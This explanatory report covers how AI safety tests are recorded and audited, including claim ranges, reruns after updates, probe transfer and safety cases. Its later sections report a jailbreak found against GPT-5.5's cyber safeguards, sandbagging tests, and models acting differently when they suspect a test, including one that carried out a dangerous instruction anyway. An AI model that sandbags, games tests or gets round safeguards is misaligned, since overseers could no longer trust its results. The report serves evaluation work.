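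In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) read twelve papers and scored each from 0 to 1 on how fully it disclosed five subjects: the benchmark's identity, the harness, the model settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers disclosed what it cost to run the models, and none identified the software environment fully enough for others to reproduce it exactly. The sample is small, and one person did all the scoring in a single pass.

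The best evidence about safety reports comes from *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), which applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven, which included an example question, full details of elicitation and a statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

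Reporting also varied within a single document. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test but only 8 of 22 for another. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the developers could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues believe reports have become more detailed over time.

Differences between published scores are hard to explain when the test conditions weren't recorded. Published scores for the model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, include both 63.7 and 48.8. Batzner and colleagues cite this example because the test software turned out to be the cause. Ghosh and colleagues analysed data that included 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric. In 94 of those cases, the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. The threshold makes no allowance for chance, so some of those differences may be due to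 chance alone.

### Official guidance

In January 2026, NIST published NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide to automated benchmark tests that covers agents as well as chat models. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and in July an international network of government institutes published a document that still linked to the January draft. NIST has since started work on other kinds of test. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until February 2027 on a draft about uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves people's performance at a task.

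The July document comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. It is the network's first guidance of this kind, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document advises testers to make their protocol resemble real use as closely as is practical. It also advises them to record each change they make to the protocol along the way, such as rewording prompts to reduce refusals, with the reason for the change and its effect on the results.

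The document covers automated tests, mainly of capability. It excludes red-teaming (including automated refusal tests), tests of agents, tests of what a model tends to do, and the interpretation of results. Much of its advice would still be useful for a refusal test, but it doesn't cover which conditions to record when a model can call tools. For that, the network refers testers to the NIST draft, among other texts.

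The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further than either because it includes commitments on how developers test models that pose systemic risks. Elicitation has to match the abilities of likely misusers and also the expected use of the model, and matching the expected use can require a separate test. According to a footnote in the network's document, the Code also requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

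According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories to the Code must submit a safety and security report before releasing a model and keep detailed records for at least ten years. They must also allow a safety margin for uncertainties, such as whether testers brought out a model's full abilities. Signing is optional, since developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. Enforcement of the underlying rules began in August 2026.

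The documentation the Code requires is mainly for the EU's AI Office. Developers don't have to publish more than summaries of it, and only where these help to reduce risks. The AI Office may therefore be able to compare the test conditions with the deployment conditions when a customer can't.

### A record of the test and a range for the claim

A complete record of the test conditions is still not a statement of where the result applies. "We tested at temperature 0.7" describes what happened. "The failure rate stays below 3% at any temperature from 0.7 to 1" is a claim about conditions that the testers may not have tried. In the notation for test and deployment conditions, the record gives c and an estimate of p(c). A range is a set R of conditions, with the claim that

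p(d) ≤ L for every d in R

where L is the highest acceptable failure rate. If R contains only c, the claim is safe but of little use, because hardly any deployment will match the test exactly. A wider range needs further tests or a good reason to think that a condition makes no difference.

Testing every combination of conditions is impractical. Eight conditions with three possible values each give 3^8, or 6,561, combinations. Changing one condition at a time from a starting point takes only 17 tests (1 + 8 × 2), but misses failures that occur only when two conditions change together. For example, a model might refuse reliably with tools under a strict system prompt, and in chat under a permissive one, but not with tools under a permissive one. Testers can reduce this risk by also testing the combinations most likely in deployment.

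An accurate record of a test's conditions can still leave readers with the wrong conclusion. Reed and colleagues describe such a case in the o3 report, which included a test on solving problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI stated that it had used multiple-choice questions with one correct answer. In this format, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, where they had to identify every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format had probably reached its ceiling, although the questions also changed slightly between the two versions. OpenAI could not have mentioned the difference, because SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, but a claim limited to the easier format would have discouraged readers from concluding that the models were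 equally capable.

OpenAI's list comes closest to requiring a range. It includes how closely the tested setup reflects the broader claim, and OpenAI also wants evidence from testers of how well the result generalises. But OpenAI doesn't specify the form of the answer, so a tester could give a sentence of reassurance instead of a list of conditions.

None of the other formats fully records the range of conditions under which a check is valid. STREAM includes results under alternative conditions, which could help establish that range. It also includes the evidence that would overturn a conclusion, but this usually concerns the model's score, such as whether it matches human experts, rather than the deployment conditions. Evaluation Cards has fields for a benchmark's intended uses and known limitations, but these are the same for every model tested on it. EvalCards lists the languages and input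 types tested, because a developer may advertise many languages and test only one. Every Eval Ever has no field for the range in its main description.

The EU Code requires developers to repeat their full risk assessment if the foreseeable circumstances behind their justification no longer hold, or if the model's use or integration into other systems changes substantially. To apply the first condition, developers need to know which circumstances their justification depends on, so they have a reason to record those circumstances.

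### A worked example

Suppose a bank wants to use a model in its customer-service chat and tests whether the model refuses harmful requests. The table gives an invented record of this test, with the range in a separate column.

| Item | What the testers did | Range they claim |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model A, release of 14 September 2026 | This release only |
| System prompt | The bank's own prompt, attached in full | This prompt only |
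| Questions and format | 400 harmful requests in English, free-text answers | Direct requests in English, without jailbreaks |
| Tools | None | No tools |
| Harness | One message sent straight to the model | First answer in a conversation |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, repeated at 1.0 | Temperature 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Answers per prompt | 10 at each temperature | Failure rate per answer |
| Budget | 1,000 tokens per answer | Up to 1,000 tokens |
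| Scorer | Judge B at temperature 0, policy attached | Harm as the policy defines it |
| Calibration data | Human labels for 200 harmless answers from Model A and 100 harmful ones from an older model | Answers in a similar style |
| Date | 20 to 22 October 2026 | Until the model or system prompt changes |
| Claim | Fewer than 3% of answers give harmful help | Within the limits above |

At temperature 0.7, the judge flagged 48 of 4,000 answers, or 1.2%. These came from only 19 of the 400 prompts, so the answers were not independent. With m answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same prompt, n answers carry about as much information as

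n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. If ρ is 0.3, that is 4,000/3.7, or about 1,080. The upper end of the 95% interval is then about 1.9%. In the human-labelled sample, the judge missed 5 of the 100 harmful answers. If its true miss rate were as high as 11%, which a sample of that size can't exclude, the upper end would rise to about 2.1%. The result at temperature 1.0 was similar, so the claim of less than 3% seems reasonable within its range, provided that nothing unexpected happens between the two temperatures.

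The record also shows that the testers took their harmful answers from an older model because Model A gave too few. If Model A phrases harmful answers differently, the judge may miss more than the measured 5% of them. A reader who saw only "judge validated on 300 answers" would have no reason to suspect this problem.

If the bank later gives the model a tool for looking up accounts, anyone with the record can see that the test doesn't cover it. The claim also doesn't cover a user who keeps asking, since it concerns single answers, but the data provide some information about that case. With ten tries each, 4.8% of the prompts produced at least one flagged answer, whereas the formula for independent tries predicts 11%. The testers can report the 4.8% only because they recorded how many answers they drew for each prompt.

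### Objections to detailed records

Recording all these conditions takes time, and developers often test under pressure to release. Ghosh and colleagues note that people have been slow to adopt documentation they must fill in by hand. Software can record much of this information automatically, since it already has the model version, temperature, tools and token limits. Batzner and colleagues provide programs that convert the logs of three widely used test systems into their format. They also accept incomplete records so that older results can be included, and mark unknown settings as missing instead of assuming a default.

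A person still has to write the claim and its range. Writing "temperature 0.7 to 1.0" takes a few seconds, but supporting that range doubled the number of answers the bank's test needed. Dhar and colleagues argue that a reporting format should not force developers to run tests that need excessive computing. A small developer can reasonably claim a narrow range instead, as long as customers can see how narrow it is.

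Confidentiality is a harder problem. A developer may regard its best harness as a trade secret, and published test questions can end up in the training data of later models. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent organisation, such as a government institute, which then publishes a statement about them. Reed and colleagues suggest that this organisation could confirm that elicitation followed best practice. That would be evidence of the test's quality, but a customer would still not know whether the result applies to an agent with web access unless the statement also gave the range of setups the result covers. For test questions, Reed and colleagues recommend publishing a single example, with details such as the name of a pathogen removed if necessary.

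Some details would also help attackers. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found a jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had provided. They then used Codex to build a harness that applied it automatically throughout a conversation. Publishing that setup in full would have given attackers instructions for misuse. A detector's exact threshold could also be useful to them. But only a few items carry this risk. The test date, the number of answers per prompt and the judge's temperature would help an attacker little, so a report can include them even if it keeps the attack secret.

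Another objection is that people will fill in the form without thinking about it. Dhar and colleagues completed example cards from published information, and the card for OLMo 2 lists a safety score of 80.6 with "N.A" as the metric. Every entry in the safety section for Qwen3-4B-Base is "N.A". These entries are useful because outsiders made them after looking for the information. But a developer in a hurry could enter "N.A" for any condition it would prefer not to discuss.

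A carefully completed form can still describe a bad test. Ghaderi scored only whether papers disclosed their methods and warns that disclosure doesn't make a result trustworthy. Ghosh and colleagues show which fields are missing but give no grades or pass marks. A pass mark could encourage developers to fill in the easy fields and neglect difficult ones such as the range, where a vague answer would count as much as a careful one.

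## Auditing whether a safety check still holds

Even a complete record goes out of date, because developers update their models and companies change their prompts, tools and settings. An audit compares the record with the current deployment and measures whether the differences change the result:

1. List the deployment conditions under the same headings as the record.
2. Compare the two lists and mark every difference.
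3. Decide which differences could change the result.
4. Run the same test items under the recorded conditions and under the deployment conditions.
5. Test whether the two results are equivalent within a margin fixed beforehand.
6. Keep the claim, narrow it or withdraw it.

The auditor reruns the recorded conditions in step 4 because something other than the deployment, such as the judge, may have changed since the original test. If the rerun gives 87% and the recorded result was 90%, the new deployment can't have caused that 3-point drop.

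### A worked example

Suppose a pharmacy chain has an AI assistant that answers questions about medicines. Before launch, the chain sent it 4,000 difficult requests, and 90% of the answers passed. The chain now wants to let the assistant search its product leaflets.

| Condition | Record | Deployment | Could it change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Release of 3 March 2026 | The same | No |
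| System prompt | Original version | Adds an instruction to cite leaflets | Yes |
| Tools | None | Leaflet search | Yes |
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.7 | No |
| Token limit | 1,000 per answer | 2,000 per answer | No, since no answer came near the old limit |
| Judge | Version 1 | Version 1 withdrawn | Yes, so version 2 scores both runs |

The new answers will quote leaflets, so the chain also needs human labels for a sample from each run, in case the judge treats the two styles differently.

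The chain decides that a change of less than 2 points wouldn't affect its decision. If it used separate samples of requests for the two setups, the number of results it would need for each is

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / Δ²

Here p is the pass rate and Δ is the margin. The 1.645 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 1.282 from wanting an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the two pass rates are equal. With p = 0.9 and Δ = 0.02, n is about 3,900. If the new setup's true pass rate were 89%, the chain would need about 11,600 results per setup for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. With 400 per setup, the 90% interval would extend about 3.5 points on either side of the estimate, so the test could never show equivalence within 2 points.

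Using the same requests for both setups usually reduces the number. If d is the share of requests whose result differs between the setups, the chain needs

n = d × (1.645 + 1.282)² / Δ²

Suppose it runs all 4,000 requests under both setups, and 3,600 pass under the old setup and 3,564 under the new one. If 150 requests pass only under the old setup and 114 only under the new one, d is 6.6%, and about 1,400 requests would have been enough. The pass rate falls by 0.9 points, and the 90% interval for that fall, from 0.2 to 1.6 points, lies inside the margin.

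The larger sample is still useful for examining particular kinds of request. The chain had decided beforehand to analyse questions about children's doses separately. On those 400 requests, the pass rate fell by 7.5 points (interval 4.7 to 10.3). On the other 3,600, it fell by 0.2 points (interval −0.5 to 0.8). The chain can therefore keep the claim for other questions, but has to withdraw it for children's doses until it fixes the problem.

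Developers more often test for a difference than for equivalence. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant on the same safety items using a McNemar test, which uses only the items whose result changed. The score for sexual content fell from 0.857 to 0.806, and OpenAI marked the drop as significant. The score for hate fell further, from 0.904 to 0.827, but OpenAI did not mark that drop, so a reader who took the missing mark to mean "no change" would overlook the larger of the two.

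### Partial designs and their risk

The pharmacy chain has one product, so it needs only two sets of conditions. A developer that wants a claim to cover many customers has to test many more. Four harnesses, four temperatures, three system prompts and two answer formats make 96 combinations. With the 876 prompts that Larsen used and five answers to each, a full test would require 420,480 answers, and the developer would have to repeat it for the next model.

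Changing one condition at a time from a starting point takes 10 combinations, or 43,800 answers. A better partial design takes 16 combinations, or 70,080 answers, and includes every pair of settings at least once. But those 16 include only a third of the 48 ways to combine a harness, a temperature and a system prompt, so the test would probably miss a failure that occurs only with one particular combination of the three.

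Partial designs work well when each change has the same effect whatever the other settings are. This assumption fails in AgentHarm, where tools lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate by about 7 points without a jailbreak and by 43 points with one. An auditor who tested tools and the jailbreak separately and added the effects would have expected the model to refuse about 66% of jailbroken requests with tools, but it refused only 29.5%.

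The auditor can test the combinations of conditions that look most dangerous as well as those most likely in deployment. The claim should cover only the tested combinations, unless there is good reason to believe the conditions don't interact.

### METR's change of tasks and software

Sometimes the measuring instrument changes while the model stays the same. When METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 in January, it expanded its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and moved from its own test software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which AISI developed. Estimates for the same models shifted considerably. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

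METR re-measured 14 of the 33 models that had old estimates. It left out the others partly because some were no longer publicly available. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time shortened from 165 to 131 days. Someone who compares a new model's score with an old model's original score could mistake part of that shift for progress.

To separate the two changes, METR ran the old tasks on both systems with five models. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in Vivaria. METR also ran the new tasks on both systems with three of the models, so those three were tested on every combination of task set and system. The table shows the results for o3.

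| o3's time horizon | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

If the two changes had acted independently, the new tasks in Inspect would have given about 96 minutes (78 × 116/94). The mismatch may be due to chance, since the 95% intervals are wide (49 to 171 minutes for the first figure). METR attributes most of the shifts between versions to the new tasks and random noise, and a relatively small share to the software.

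METR also notes that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals are so wide that this is weak evidence that the two versions measure the same thing. The direct comparison of the two systems on the same tasks is much more informative.

### Probes after a model update

A probe can stop working when its model is updated, because the update may change the activations the probe reads. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open-weight models and applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Some updates were quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. Others were fine-tuning, which is further training, here using low-compute methods that add a small set of new weights.

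Quantization did little harm, lowering AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of the tested combinations of probe, layer and update. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell that much in 43% to 54% of combinations, and about one probe in seven dropped below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. Probes for personal data were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of all their combinations, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

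AUROC also understated the practical loss. For probes that detect harmful prompts, AUROC fell by a median of only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, October 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Tsatsos used XSTest to train probes on four base models, which have had no chat training, then applied each probe unchanged to two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's written reasoning. AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on prompts from a second benchmark, OR-Bench. Tsatsos describes the accuracy as similar but does not claim to have demonstrated equivalence, since the interval for one model still allowed a loss of 0.045.

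These findings conflict less than they seem to. Duan's most stable probes also used XSTest, so both studies found that this distinction survives further training fairly well. Tsatsos also chose layers where the classes were easy to separate, while Duan tested six fixed layers. An auditor shouldn't assume that a probe for personal data would be as stable.

The probes' thresholds transferred badly even where their ranking of prompts remained accurate. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound alarming on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models.

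There is no obvious shortcut for predicting these failures. Tsatsos measured how far the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated inside each successor, but the angle didn't predict the change in AUROC. Duan trained a model to predict which probes would fail, using information available before the update. Its predictions helped in choosing which probes to check first, but Duan warns that they can't replace re-measurement.

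The problem may be easy to repair once an auditor finds it. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and updated models, fitted a mapping from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 failing cases in a test of 216. A case counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC, which is a lenient standard, but the typical recovery was nearly complete for personal data and harmful prompts.

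### When to reopen a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An audit's findings matter most if the safety case lists the events that require an audit.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that a safety case define these events in advance. Examples include a model update, a jump in capabilities, a wider deployment and new information about threats. The safety case should also state the model version and deployment context it applies to, and the capability levels beyond which it no longer holds.

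The safety case under review was that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. Google DeepMind extended it to "immediate successors" within four months, and the reviewers object that this limit isn't tied to anything measurable. They also point out that developers work to improve abilities such as planning and awareness of context, which make a model more useful but could undermine an argument that it is unable to cause harm. Google DeepMind's general safety framework has a similar gap. It allows updates to safety cases "if deemed necessary", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) asks for more detail on what would make an update necessary.

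Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured tracking each assumption along with its evidence, so that it is clear which assumptions new information may have overturned. Reviews done only on a fixed schedule can come too late when things change quickly and waste effort when they don't. But an event can trigger a review only if someone notices it, so a fixed review date is still a sensible backup for gradual changes such as falling prices.

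Unannounced changes require regular measurement. *RADE* (2026) proposes running a fixed set of requests through successive versions of a system and calculating

drift = share of requests whose outcome changes

In the pharmacy example, drift is 6.6%, although the pass rate fell by only 0.9 points. The auditor also needs to measure the drift between two runs of the unchanged system, because random sampling alone changes some outcomes. Drift doesn't include changes to an answer's content that leave its category the same.

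The standard for passing a review also matters. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a template for keeping a safety case valid after updates. One argument in the template is that the new version shows no statistically significant degradation, but a small enough test will nearly always produce that result. Elsewhere, the paper uses a better standard, a margin fixed beforehand.

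Repeating a safety test after each update assumes that models change in separate steps. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that a test of a fixed model remains valid until the next update, but that this doesn't hold if the model keeps learning from its users. Such a model would have no single event after which to repeat the test.

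### Whether the model believes it is being tested

An auditor can set the sampling temperature but can't directly control whether the model believes it is being tested. This belief could bias a result in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it believes that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one can. The model had an incentive to score below 50%, but it answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. However, Apollo found signs of test awareness in 52% of the samples, and in none of the comparison samples, which lacked the incentive. According to OpenAI, some samples explicitly called the task a sandbagging or deception test. The incentive itself therefore probably revealed the test. The model may have no tendency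 to sandbag, or it may have answered honestly because it recognized what Apollo was looking for.

Researchers can study the effect by telling the model which situation it is in. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, presented each of 20 tasks as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a live user, and as a standalone request. Each task had two wordings, and each model answered every version seven times, for a total of 840 answers per model.

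OLMo-3-Instruct refused 59.3% of the time under the evaluation label, 55.0% under the live-user label and 47.5% with neither. It gave harmful help in 3.6% of answers under the evaluation label and 7.1% under the live-user label. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, refused about 20 percentage points less often under the evaluation label than under the live-user label. A test labelled as an evaluation would therefore make OLMo look safer than it is with users and make Llama look less safe.

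This was a small pilot, and one task produced 29 of OLMo's 48 harmful answers. When a second judge scored the answers, the direction of OLMo's result stayed the same, but most of the differences between model families were no longer significant. Burnat and Davidson estimate that comparing OLMo's refusals under the evaluation and live-user labels would require 884 tasks. The evaluation label also mentions safety, which alone could make a model's answers more cautious, and a model may not treat either label as true.

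Another approach looks for suspicion in the model's written reasoning. *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots, found it in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of longer ones in which the model received feedback from its actions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes with suspicion and 39% of those without. If suspicion caused this difference and never occurred in real use, the test would understate the unsafe rate by

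share of episodes with suspicion × (39% − 24%)

With suspicion in 20% of episodes, that is 3 points. But the episodes that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways, and suspicion doesn't always lead to caution. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where refusing might be correct, but carried out the dangerous instruction anyway.

Experiments that alter the reasoning give mixed results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which thoughts about being tested reduced covert actions, and another in which they had little effect on benchmark behaviour. A lack of written suspicion is weak evidence that a model is unaware of a test, because Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 doesn't always put its awareness into words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking the model afterwards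 doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test during the task.

An auditor can also vary the cues by running the same items in more and less realistic settings, then report both results. Burnat and Davidson recommend rewording the cues regularly, since developers could otherwise train a model to behave consistently under the published ones. Replaying real conversations removes many artificial cues, but OpenAI warns that such results hold only for one point in time, because traffic and its own processing systems change.

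### Who can audit, and with what access

A customer with ordinary access can do much of an audit. The pharmacy chain controls its own system prompt, tools and harness, and can run its requests under both setups. It usually can't inspect activations or bring back a model version that the provider has withdrawn. Anyone with an open-weight model can keep the old version and test probes on both the old and new versions, but won't know how another company has deployed the model.

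Outside evaluators sometimes get special access. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has let METR and Apollo see its models' reasoning traces, without which Apollo could not have seen the signs of test awareness. But special access doesn't guarantee that evaluators test the product customers will use. Apollo tested an earlier, representative version of GPT-5.5. AISI broke the model's cyber safeguards and OpenAI then updated them, but AISI couldn't verify the final setup because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

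Reviewers can also examine a safety case without running the model. The review of Google DeepMind's case took six people about one day a week for three months. They found gaps in the argument but couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether the case covered only the language model or also its harness, memory and tools. Without those details, an auditor can't even complete the list of deployment conditions.

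The developer has the most access to the model but also the strongest interest in a favourable result. The company that deploys the model knows the most about its actual use. An independent auditor could choose the test items and set the margin, while the developer supplies the old and new versions and the deploying company supplies its prompts, tools and a sample of its traffic. The auditor would also need enough access to confirm that the tested version and safeguards are the ones in use.
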